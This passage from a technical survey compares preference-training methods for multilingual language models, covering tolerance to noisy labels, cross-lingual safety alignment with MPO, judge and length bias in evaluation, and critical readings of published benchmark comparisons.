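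The sigmoid loss also drops DPO's extra weight on pairs that contradict the policy. A pair at a margin of −1.0 has the same weight as one at 1.0 (0.20), and at −4.0 the weight is only 0.02. This means that correct labels also get almost no weight when they strongly contradict the policy, though they may be the ones the model most needs to learn from.

The sigmoid loss was 3 points ahead of DPO with no flipped labels, so not all of its lead with 40% of labels flipped comes from tolerance to the added errors. UltraFeedback already contains errors, which may explain part of that 3-point lead.

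Estimates of how much random label errors hurt DPO vary. Flipping 20% of the labels lowered its performance by 2 to 3 points in this study, but by up to 14.4% in the experiments for *ROPO*. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposed an alternative loss, Dr. DPO. With 40% of training labels flipped, it ranked 58.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 55.3% for cDPO. *CompassDPO* (2026) found that Dr. DPO was the best of the older methods with up to 30% of labels flipped, and that only its own method did better.

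All of these experiments flipped labels at random, whereas translation reverses some kinds of pair far more often than others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead estimates a separate error probability for each pair. A pair with a probability of 0.5 gets no weight, and above 0.5 the loss can reverse the label. This suits translated pairs better in principle, but a wrong estimate can make the loss reverse a correct label.

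None of these losses removes a confound, and rDPO can make one worse. For the Spanish pairs, whose labels are 57% accurate, $\varepsilon$ would be 0.43, and at the start of training rDPO would give every pair about seven times the weight it has in DPO. For quality, this makes up for the wrong labels. But the chosen response has more traces of translation in every pair, so rDPO also pushes the model towards translationese about seven times as strongly. It makes sense to run the surface classifier before choosing any of these losses.

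### CAPO's relative weighting

*CAPO* aims at pairs whose two answers are close in quality. Its loss drops the reference model and adds the ratio of the two log-probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CAPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]+\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

The settings were $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=2$. According to the paper, the ratio grows as the model becomes more confident in the chosen answer, so clear pairs get more weight than near-ties.

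The printed formula doesn't do this, because log-probabilities are negative. If the chosen answer has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −60, the ratio is 0.67. If the values are swapped, it is 1.5. The ratio falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely, so the extra term works against the rest of the loss. For two nearly identical answers the ratio is about 1, which adds 2 inside the sigmoid and cuts the loss from 0.69 to 0.13 before the model has learned anything. This offset could explain much of CAPO's low training loss, which the paper treats as a sign of stable training. Anyone using the method should check which version the released code computes.

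The training set had only 100 post-edited translations in each of eight languages. On the multilingual version of MT-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 7.03 out of 10 before training, 7.09 after DPO and 7.40 after CAPO. Chinese gained the most, from 6.55 to 7.62, while German fell from 7.43 to 7.07 even though the training pairs included German. The paper's main result is a 16% lead over DPO in ranking pairs correctly, scored by log-probabilities without a reference model. This comparison favours CAPO because CAPO trains that score directly and DPO doesn't.

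Even if the weighting worked as described, it would deal only with weak pairs. A pair with a clear preference but the wrong label would still count in full, and so would a pair with a confound. Removing near-ties during the audit has much the same effect and is easier to check.

### Matching the English reward gap

A model may already refuse harmful requests reliably in English, but translated safety pairs are a poor way to teach it the same behaviour in other languages. *MPO* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's English behaviour as the target.

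They measure it by the reward gap, the difference between the average log-probability per token of a safe answer and that of an unsafe one:

$$G=\frac{\log\pi(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}-\frac{\log\pi(y_l\mid x)}{|y_l|}$$

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average gap in per-token log-probability between safe and unsafe answers was 1.58 in English and 0.04 in Bengali. A typical token in a safe answer was therefore almost five times as probable as one in an unsafe answer in English, but only 4% more probable in Bengali. The model failed to refuse 9% of the harmful prompts in English and 55% in Bengali.

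MPO trains the gap in the target language, $G_t$, to match the gap that the frozen reference model has for the English original, $G_e$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MPO}}=(\beta G_t-G_e)^2+\lVert h_e-h_{e,\text{ref}}\rVert^2$$

Here $h_e$ is the model's internal representation of the English prompt, and the second term keeps it close to the original so that the model's English doesn't deteriorate. Like IPO, MPO trains toward a set gap instead of an ever wider one, but its target differs from pair to pair. If the English model's gap between two answers is small, the target gap in Bengali is small too.

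The researchers translated 100 English safety pairs into six languages with Google Translate, which gave 700 pairs including the originals. The table shows the share of harmful prompts in the MultiJail test that Llama failed to refuse. The average covers six languages, including English.

| Training | Average | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 49.5% | 37.8% |
| DPO | 14.7% | 22.9% | 37.1% |
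| rDPO | 33.3% | 50.8% | 56.8% |
| MPO | 6.0% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

DPO hardly helped in Swahili, and rDPO made results there much worse. This is another reason not to rely on rDPO, which has done well only with artificial errors in English. MPO's advantage was smaller with Gemma-2-9B, where the average fell from 11.0% to 6.8%. Llama's average scores outside English barely changed on tests of conversation and general knowledge, so it didn't become safer just by refusing everything.

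Each pair's own English gap seems to matter. When Zhao and colleagues replaced these gaps with a constant of 1.58, the training set average, the gains were limited. Larger constants made the model safer but damaged its general ability. Using the Bengali gap as the target raised the average failure rate to 58.2%. MPO did better than the other methods with each of three NLLB translation models of different sizes, so it doesn't depend on an especially good translator.

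MPO corrects how strongly the model prefers one answer, but not which answer it prefers. If translation makes a safe answer dangerous, for example by dropping "not" from a warning about mixing bleach with other cleaners, MPO will still train the model towards that answer. MPO also carries over English judgements about what is safe, which may not suit questions about alcohol or fireworks in countries with different laws. Zhao and colleagues tested it only on safety, where a refusal is often right in any language. For ordinary helpfulness, how strongly the model prefers an answer in English may be a much poorer guide to how strongly a Bengali speaker would prefer it.

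## Testing the trained model and comparing the methods

A test of the trained model has to separate the effect of the preference labels from everything else that training changes, such as the length and language of the answers. Most published comparisons do this only partly, which is one reason they disagree.

### What to compare the model with

One baseline is the model before DPO. Another is the same model after supervised training on the chosen answers, because that training alone produced about three-quarters of the improvement in languages other than English in the main test of Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding.

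A third baseline is DPO on randomly labelled pairs, which few studies include, though Zhang and colleagues did when they tested CM-Align. Training on random labels raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average win rate on general instructions from 44.1% to 46.9% and lowered its score on code from 38.9% to 32.3%. In Chinese, it raised Qwen2.5-3B's win rate by 7.9 points. Random labels contain no information about quality, so when a method gains two or three points on such a test, its labels may not be the cause.

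Each language needs its own result because an average can hide large gains and losses. In the same study, Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding lowered Qwen2.5-3B's average win rate from 26.2% to 21.4%. The win rate rose from 43.2% to 62.7% in English and from 22.2% to 52.2% in Chinese, but fell to between 3% and 13% in the other five languages. The results should include English even when improving it isn't a goal, because training on other languages can make the model's English worse.

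The share of answers in the wrong language should appear next to every score. Some evaluations instruct the judge to prefer answers in the language of the prompt, so a model can win more often just by switching to that language. Mathematics tests can have the opposite problem, because a program that reads only the final number accepts an English solution to a Chinese problem. Accuracy can then look fine while users get answers they can't read. It helps to recompute the win rate using only the prompts that both models answered in the right language.

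### Correcting for length

A length-controlled win rate estimates how often the trained model would win if its answers were as long as its opponent's. It comes from a logistic regression on the judge's decisions:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\big(a + b\tanh(\Delta/s) + c_x\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $c_x$ allows for prompts that favour one model. The number $b$ measures how much the judge rewards length, and $a$ is the advantage that remains. The length-controlled win rate removes the length term and averages $\sigma(a+c_x)$ over all prompts.

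Suppose $a=0.1$, $b=0.4$ and $c_x=0$, and the trained model's answers are always one standard deviation longer. The model then wins 60% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 52.5%. The correction removes only the effect of length, so if the judge also favors bullet points, any advantage from them remains in $a$.

### Four common test sets

| Test | What it contains | Where the non-English items come from |
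|---|---|---|
| X-AlpacaEval | 805 open-ended prompts per language, with GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent | Translation from English |
| m-ArenaHard 2.1 | 498 prompts per language in coding, creative writing and mathematics | An extension of an English set, so presumably translation |
| EuroEval | 32 datasets in the seven main CROCO languages, mostly on reading and knowledge | A mixture of original and translated items |
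| MGSM | 250 school mathematics problems in each language | Manual translation of English problems |

Yang and colleagues write that most multilingual benchmarks are machine translations of English ones, and their own experiments used translated questions for both training and testing. A higher score on such a test shows that the model handles translated questions better, but not how it would answer a Spanish speaker who writes informally, makes a typo and asks about a local tax form.

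MGSM avoids most translation errors because people translated it, and its numeric answers can be graded without a judge. But its problems were still written first in English, and it can't measure whether the German in a solution sounds natural.

EuroEval is the best of the four for local content. Its Danish tests include idioms and questions from the Danish citizenship test. Other parts are translations, including the French, German and Italian versions of MMLU, which come from Okapi and were translated with ChatGPT.

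A test also has to be within the model's ability. In the CROCO study, aya-3B scored 33.6 on a Danish grammar test before training and after all six kinds of training. On a Danish word-sense test, it scored 19.8 every time. When a score never changes, the model is usually giving the same answer to every question. Two of the seven tests in aya-3B's Danish average therefore couldn't show any improvement or damage. A test can also be too easy, as when a strong model solves nearly every MGSM problem before training and its score has little room to rise.

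For a new language, it is worth writing a few hundred open-ended prompts from scratch on subjects users will ask about, and keeping them out of the training data.

### How the judge changes the result

Yang and colleagues scored the same Llama models on X-AlpacaEval with two judges. The table gives the gain in plain win rate after two rounds of Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding.

| Language | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | GPT-4o as judge |
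|---|---|---|
| English | +9.2 | +4.7 |
| Spanish | +3.1 | +7.1 |
| Russian | +11.4 | +20.0 |
| German | +7.4 | +16.7 |
| French | +6.2 | +12.3 |

Scores improved in every language with both judges, but English had the second-largest gain with GPT-4 Turbo and the smallest with GPT-4o. Whether the method helps English more than German therefore depends on the judge. Part of the difference may come from the scoring settings, which the researchers reused from GPT-4 Turbo because none had been calibrated for GPT-4o.

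The leaderboard also suggests that these judges measure something narrower than general ability. In English, the untrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 24.9% of its comparisons and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 won only 15.6%, though few people who had used both models would have ranked Llama higher.

In the CROCO study, changing the judge made some gains disappear. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on m-ArenaHard of each seven-language DPO model against its own base model, so 50% means no change.

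| Language | EuroLLM-9B, Qwen3.6 as judge | EuroLLM-9B, Magistral as judge | aya-3B, Qwen3.6 as judge | aya-3B, Magistral as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | 53.8% | 51.1% | 61.0% | 49.3% |
| German | 56.8% | 54.7% | 62.0% | 53.3% |
| English | 54.9% | 56.9% | 55.5% | 47.4% |
| Spanish | 57.0% | 53.0% | 61.3% | 54.9% |
| French | 58.3% | 54.4% | 60.1% | 53.5% |
| Italian | 54.5% | 53.9% | 60.7% | 50.4% |
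| Dutch | 58.4% | 55.2% | 66.3% | 53.7% |

With Qwen3.6 as the judge, aya-3B beat its base model in all seven languages. With Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, as the judge, its win rate was below 50% in Danish and English. The standard errors on this test run up to about 2.7 points, so those two results don't show that training made the model worse. But none of the seven results with Magistral is clearly above 50% either.

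Zhang and colleagues, who developed CROCO, have some reason to trust Qwen3.6 more than Magistral, because it was more accurate on M-RewardBench (90.8% against 78.9%). As with pair accuracy, a judge's mistakes pull the win rate towards 50%. They multiply the true lead by $2a-1$, where $a$ is the judge's accuracy. This factor is 0.82 for Qwen3.6 and 0.58 for Magistral.

EuroLLM-9B's average lead over 50% was 6.2 points with Qwen3.6 and 4.2 with Magistral. Magistral's lower accuracy can explain this drop, since it should have reduced the lead to about 4.4 points. For aya-3B, the lead fell from 11.0 points to 1.8. Lower accuracy can't explain much of that drop, since it should have reduced the lead only to about 7.8 points.

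One possible cause is that Qwen3.6 comes from the same model family as the reward model that ranked the training pairs. If both models score the same features highly, DPO trains the policy to produce those features, and the judge then gives it higher scores. This doesn't explain why EuroLLM-9B, which was trained using the same reward model, held up so well. It is still a good reason to choose a judge from a different family and to report a second judge's results, even when that judge is weaker.

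Native readers should make the final check, particularly on naturalness, which model judges assess badly. The CROCO study had no human evaluation, so its win rates come only from its two model judges. The test with readers can be fairly small if the improvement is large. An 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 60% requires about 200 comparisons, excluding ties, while a true win rate of 55% requires about 800. The comparison should be blind, like the audit of the training pairs.

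### MAPO and Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding on MGSM

Yang and colleagues reran MAPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct twice, once with the same number of samples as their own method and once with the same amount of training data. The average covers the five languages.

| Language | Untrained | Supervised | MAPO, equal samples | MAPO, equal data | Language Imbalance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 70.0% | 68.0% | 66.8% | 71.6% | 72.0% |
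| Spanish | 45.6% | 60.4% | 60.0% | 62.8% | 64.0% |
| Russian | 48.8% | 59.2% | 60.8% | 62.0% | 62.0% |
| German | 46.8% | 55.2% | 56.0% | 50.8% | 57.0% |
| French | 46.4% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 59.2% | 60.8% |
| Average | 51.5% | 59.4% | 59.2% | 61.3% | 63.2% |

Both methods were tested on the same 250 problems in each language, so the difference between their scores depends only on the problems that exactly one of them solved. Suppose there were 62 such problems, about a quarter of the test. If the methods were equally good, their scores would differ by chance by no more than about 6.2 percentage points in either direction 95% of the time.

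With equal data, the gaps to MAPO in Spanish (1.2 points) and French (1.6) are therefore too small to mean anything, and there is no gap in Russian. The German gap of 6.2 points is right at the margin of error, and one borderline result among five languages is weak evidence. MAPO also scored 5.2 points higher in German with the other sampling setup, which reduces the gap to 1.0. (The printed German score of 0.570 can't be exact, because it would mean 142.5 correct answers.) The average lead of 1.9 points is also within the margin of error.

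The gains over the untrained model are much clearer, at 10 to 18 points in every language except English. The comparison with MAPO also isn't quite even, because Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding used an answer key here and MAPO is designed to work without one.

### CM-Align's comparison on three models

Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest direct comparison, training three models with each method for one round. The table gives averages over ten languages for mathematics (MGSM) and seven for code and general instructions.

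| Task and model | Untrained | Random labels | Language Imbalance | MAPO | CM-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Llama-3.2-3B | 58.8% | 58.7% | 57.3% | 60.2% | 65.1% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | 57.0% | 57.5% | 55.6% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 57.9% | 56.8% | 54.5% | 60.2% | 61.2% |
| Code, Llama-3.2-3B | 29.4% | 29.1% | 16.1% | 37.8% | 47.4% |
| Code, Qwen2.5-3B | 46.5% | 45.6% | 55.0% | 48.1% | 59.0% |
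| Code, Llama-3-8B | 38.9% | 32.3% | 42.4% | 49.1% | 53.3% |
| General, Llama-3.2-3B | 33.6% | 32.6% | 20.5% | 39.5% | 42.8% |
| General, Qwen2.5-3B | 26.2% | 28.3% | 21.4% | 32.9% | 40.4% |
| General, Llama-3-8B | 44.1% | 46.9% | 42.7% | 51.2% | 55.3% |

CM-Align has the highest average in all nine rows. In mathematics, its lead over MAPO is clear only for Llama-3.2-3B, since the other two leads are just 0.7 and 1.0 points. It does much better than MAPO on code, where MAPO's translation model has to score programs.

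The methods rank differently on general instructions in English. Depending on the model, Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding won 63% to 73% of comparisons with GPT-3.5 Turbo, MAPO won 53% to 66%, and CM-Align won 46% to 65%. CM-Align came last of the three with every model, which the averages don't show.

For mathematics, the study also fine-tuned the models on correct solutions that GPT-4o had translated. This scored 2.4 points higher than MAPO with Llama-3.2-3B and 0.4 higher with Llama-3-8B, but 4.3 lower with Qwen2.5-3B. It needed an answer key and a much stronger translator, but it is worth trying before MAPO for a developer who has both.

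### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies tested MAPO and Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and each study's own method performed best. The two shared methods differed little in the training languages, but in languages without training pairs, their ranking was reversed between the studies. Yang and colleagues report that Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding, their own method, gained 16.2 points in those languages after one round, while MAPO with equal samples gained 8.4. In the CM-Align study, MAPO gained 4.1 points and Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding lost 6.2, although four of the five languages were the same.

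Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding had no answer key in the CM-Align study, which may explain some of this. Without one, wrong English solutions become chosen answers in every other language. The training questions and the untrained model's starting scores also differed. The single round may also have put both older methods at a disadvantage, since they were designed for several.

This can happen without bad faith, because researchers know their own method best and have usually spent longer getting it to work. The most trustworthy result for a method is therefore often the one a competing group reports. MAPO does well by that standard, because it beat random labels in all nine rows of the table above.

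### What the CROCO comparison can show

The CROCO paper claims that its method outperforms earlier multilingual methods, and its main results compare CROCO with Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding and MAPO. In German, English, Spanish and French, Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding scores 3.6 to 10.0 points lower than the untrained EuroLLM-9B, and MAPO scores 2.6 to 7.4 points lower.

These figures compare different models. Zhang and colleagues list the two as independent baselines with 8 and 13 billion parameters, and the arithmetic confirms that they are fixed models. In German, Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding scores 6.7 points below EuroLLM-9B's 47.4 and 1.7 below aya-3B's 42.4. Both subtractions give 40.7, so the Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding model is the same in both rows. The other three languages also match, apart from rounding.

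The two models also started from different bases. Yang and colleagues used Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO, while the 13-billion-parameter models in *MAPO* are Llama 2 models tuned for mathematics, which EuroEval barely tests. The comparison shows that EuroLLM-9B is a better choice than either model for these European languages, but it can't show whether either method works, because that depends on how much each model improved on its starting point. If Llama-3-8B-SFT-DPO had scored 38 in German, for instance, a score of 40.7 after training would be a success.

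The fair test of Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding is its comparison with Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding, which it beat from the same starting model. Yang and colleagues also compared its pairs with pairs from a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. GPT-4o's judgments matched 66% of the first set and 63% of the second. With 500 pairs in each set, that difference is too small to favor either, and current reward models are probably better than the one they used.

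No published experiment seems to have trained the same base model with each of CM-Align, Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding and CROCO. The results in the table below therefore come from different models and tests, and can't be used to rank the methods.

| Method | What it needs | Cost per prompt in each language | Main source of noise | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated English pairs | Labelled English pairs and a good translator | Three translations | Translation that removes or reverses the preference | Helped three older models in Chinese, Indonesian and Korean, but harmed them in Swahili and Bengali |
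| CRPO | The same | Three translations, and more computation in training | Differences in language rather than quality | Beat plain translated pairs in all 15 combinations, in its own study |
| MAPO | Questions with short, checkable answers and a translation model | Several sampled answers, each scored once | Wrong English solutions, and similar wording | Beat random labels in all nine averages reported by a competing group, Zhang and colleagues |
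| CM-Align | A way to compare answers for each task | 30 sampled answers | Errors that most English answers share | Highest average in all nine rows of its own study |
| Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding | A model that translates into the language better than it answers in it | One direct answer and one translation | Translationese | Large gains in its own study, mixed results elsewhere |
| Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding | A DPO-trained model and its exact reference model | Ten sampled answers, each scored by two models | Length, formatting and English preferences | Beat Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding from the same start, in its own study |
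| Reward model or judge | A scorer that is reliable in the language | 4 to 64 sampled answers, each scored once | The scorer's biases | EuroLLM-9B beat its base in seven languages with both judges |
| Votes from native speakers | Annotators from the regions the model will serve | One vote for training pairs, three or more for test pairs | Tastes the annotators share | Cultural pairs beat translated ones in *CARE*, though the questions also differed |
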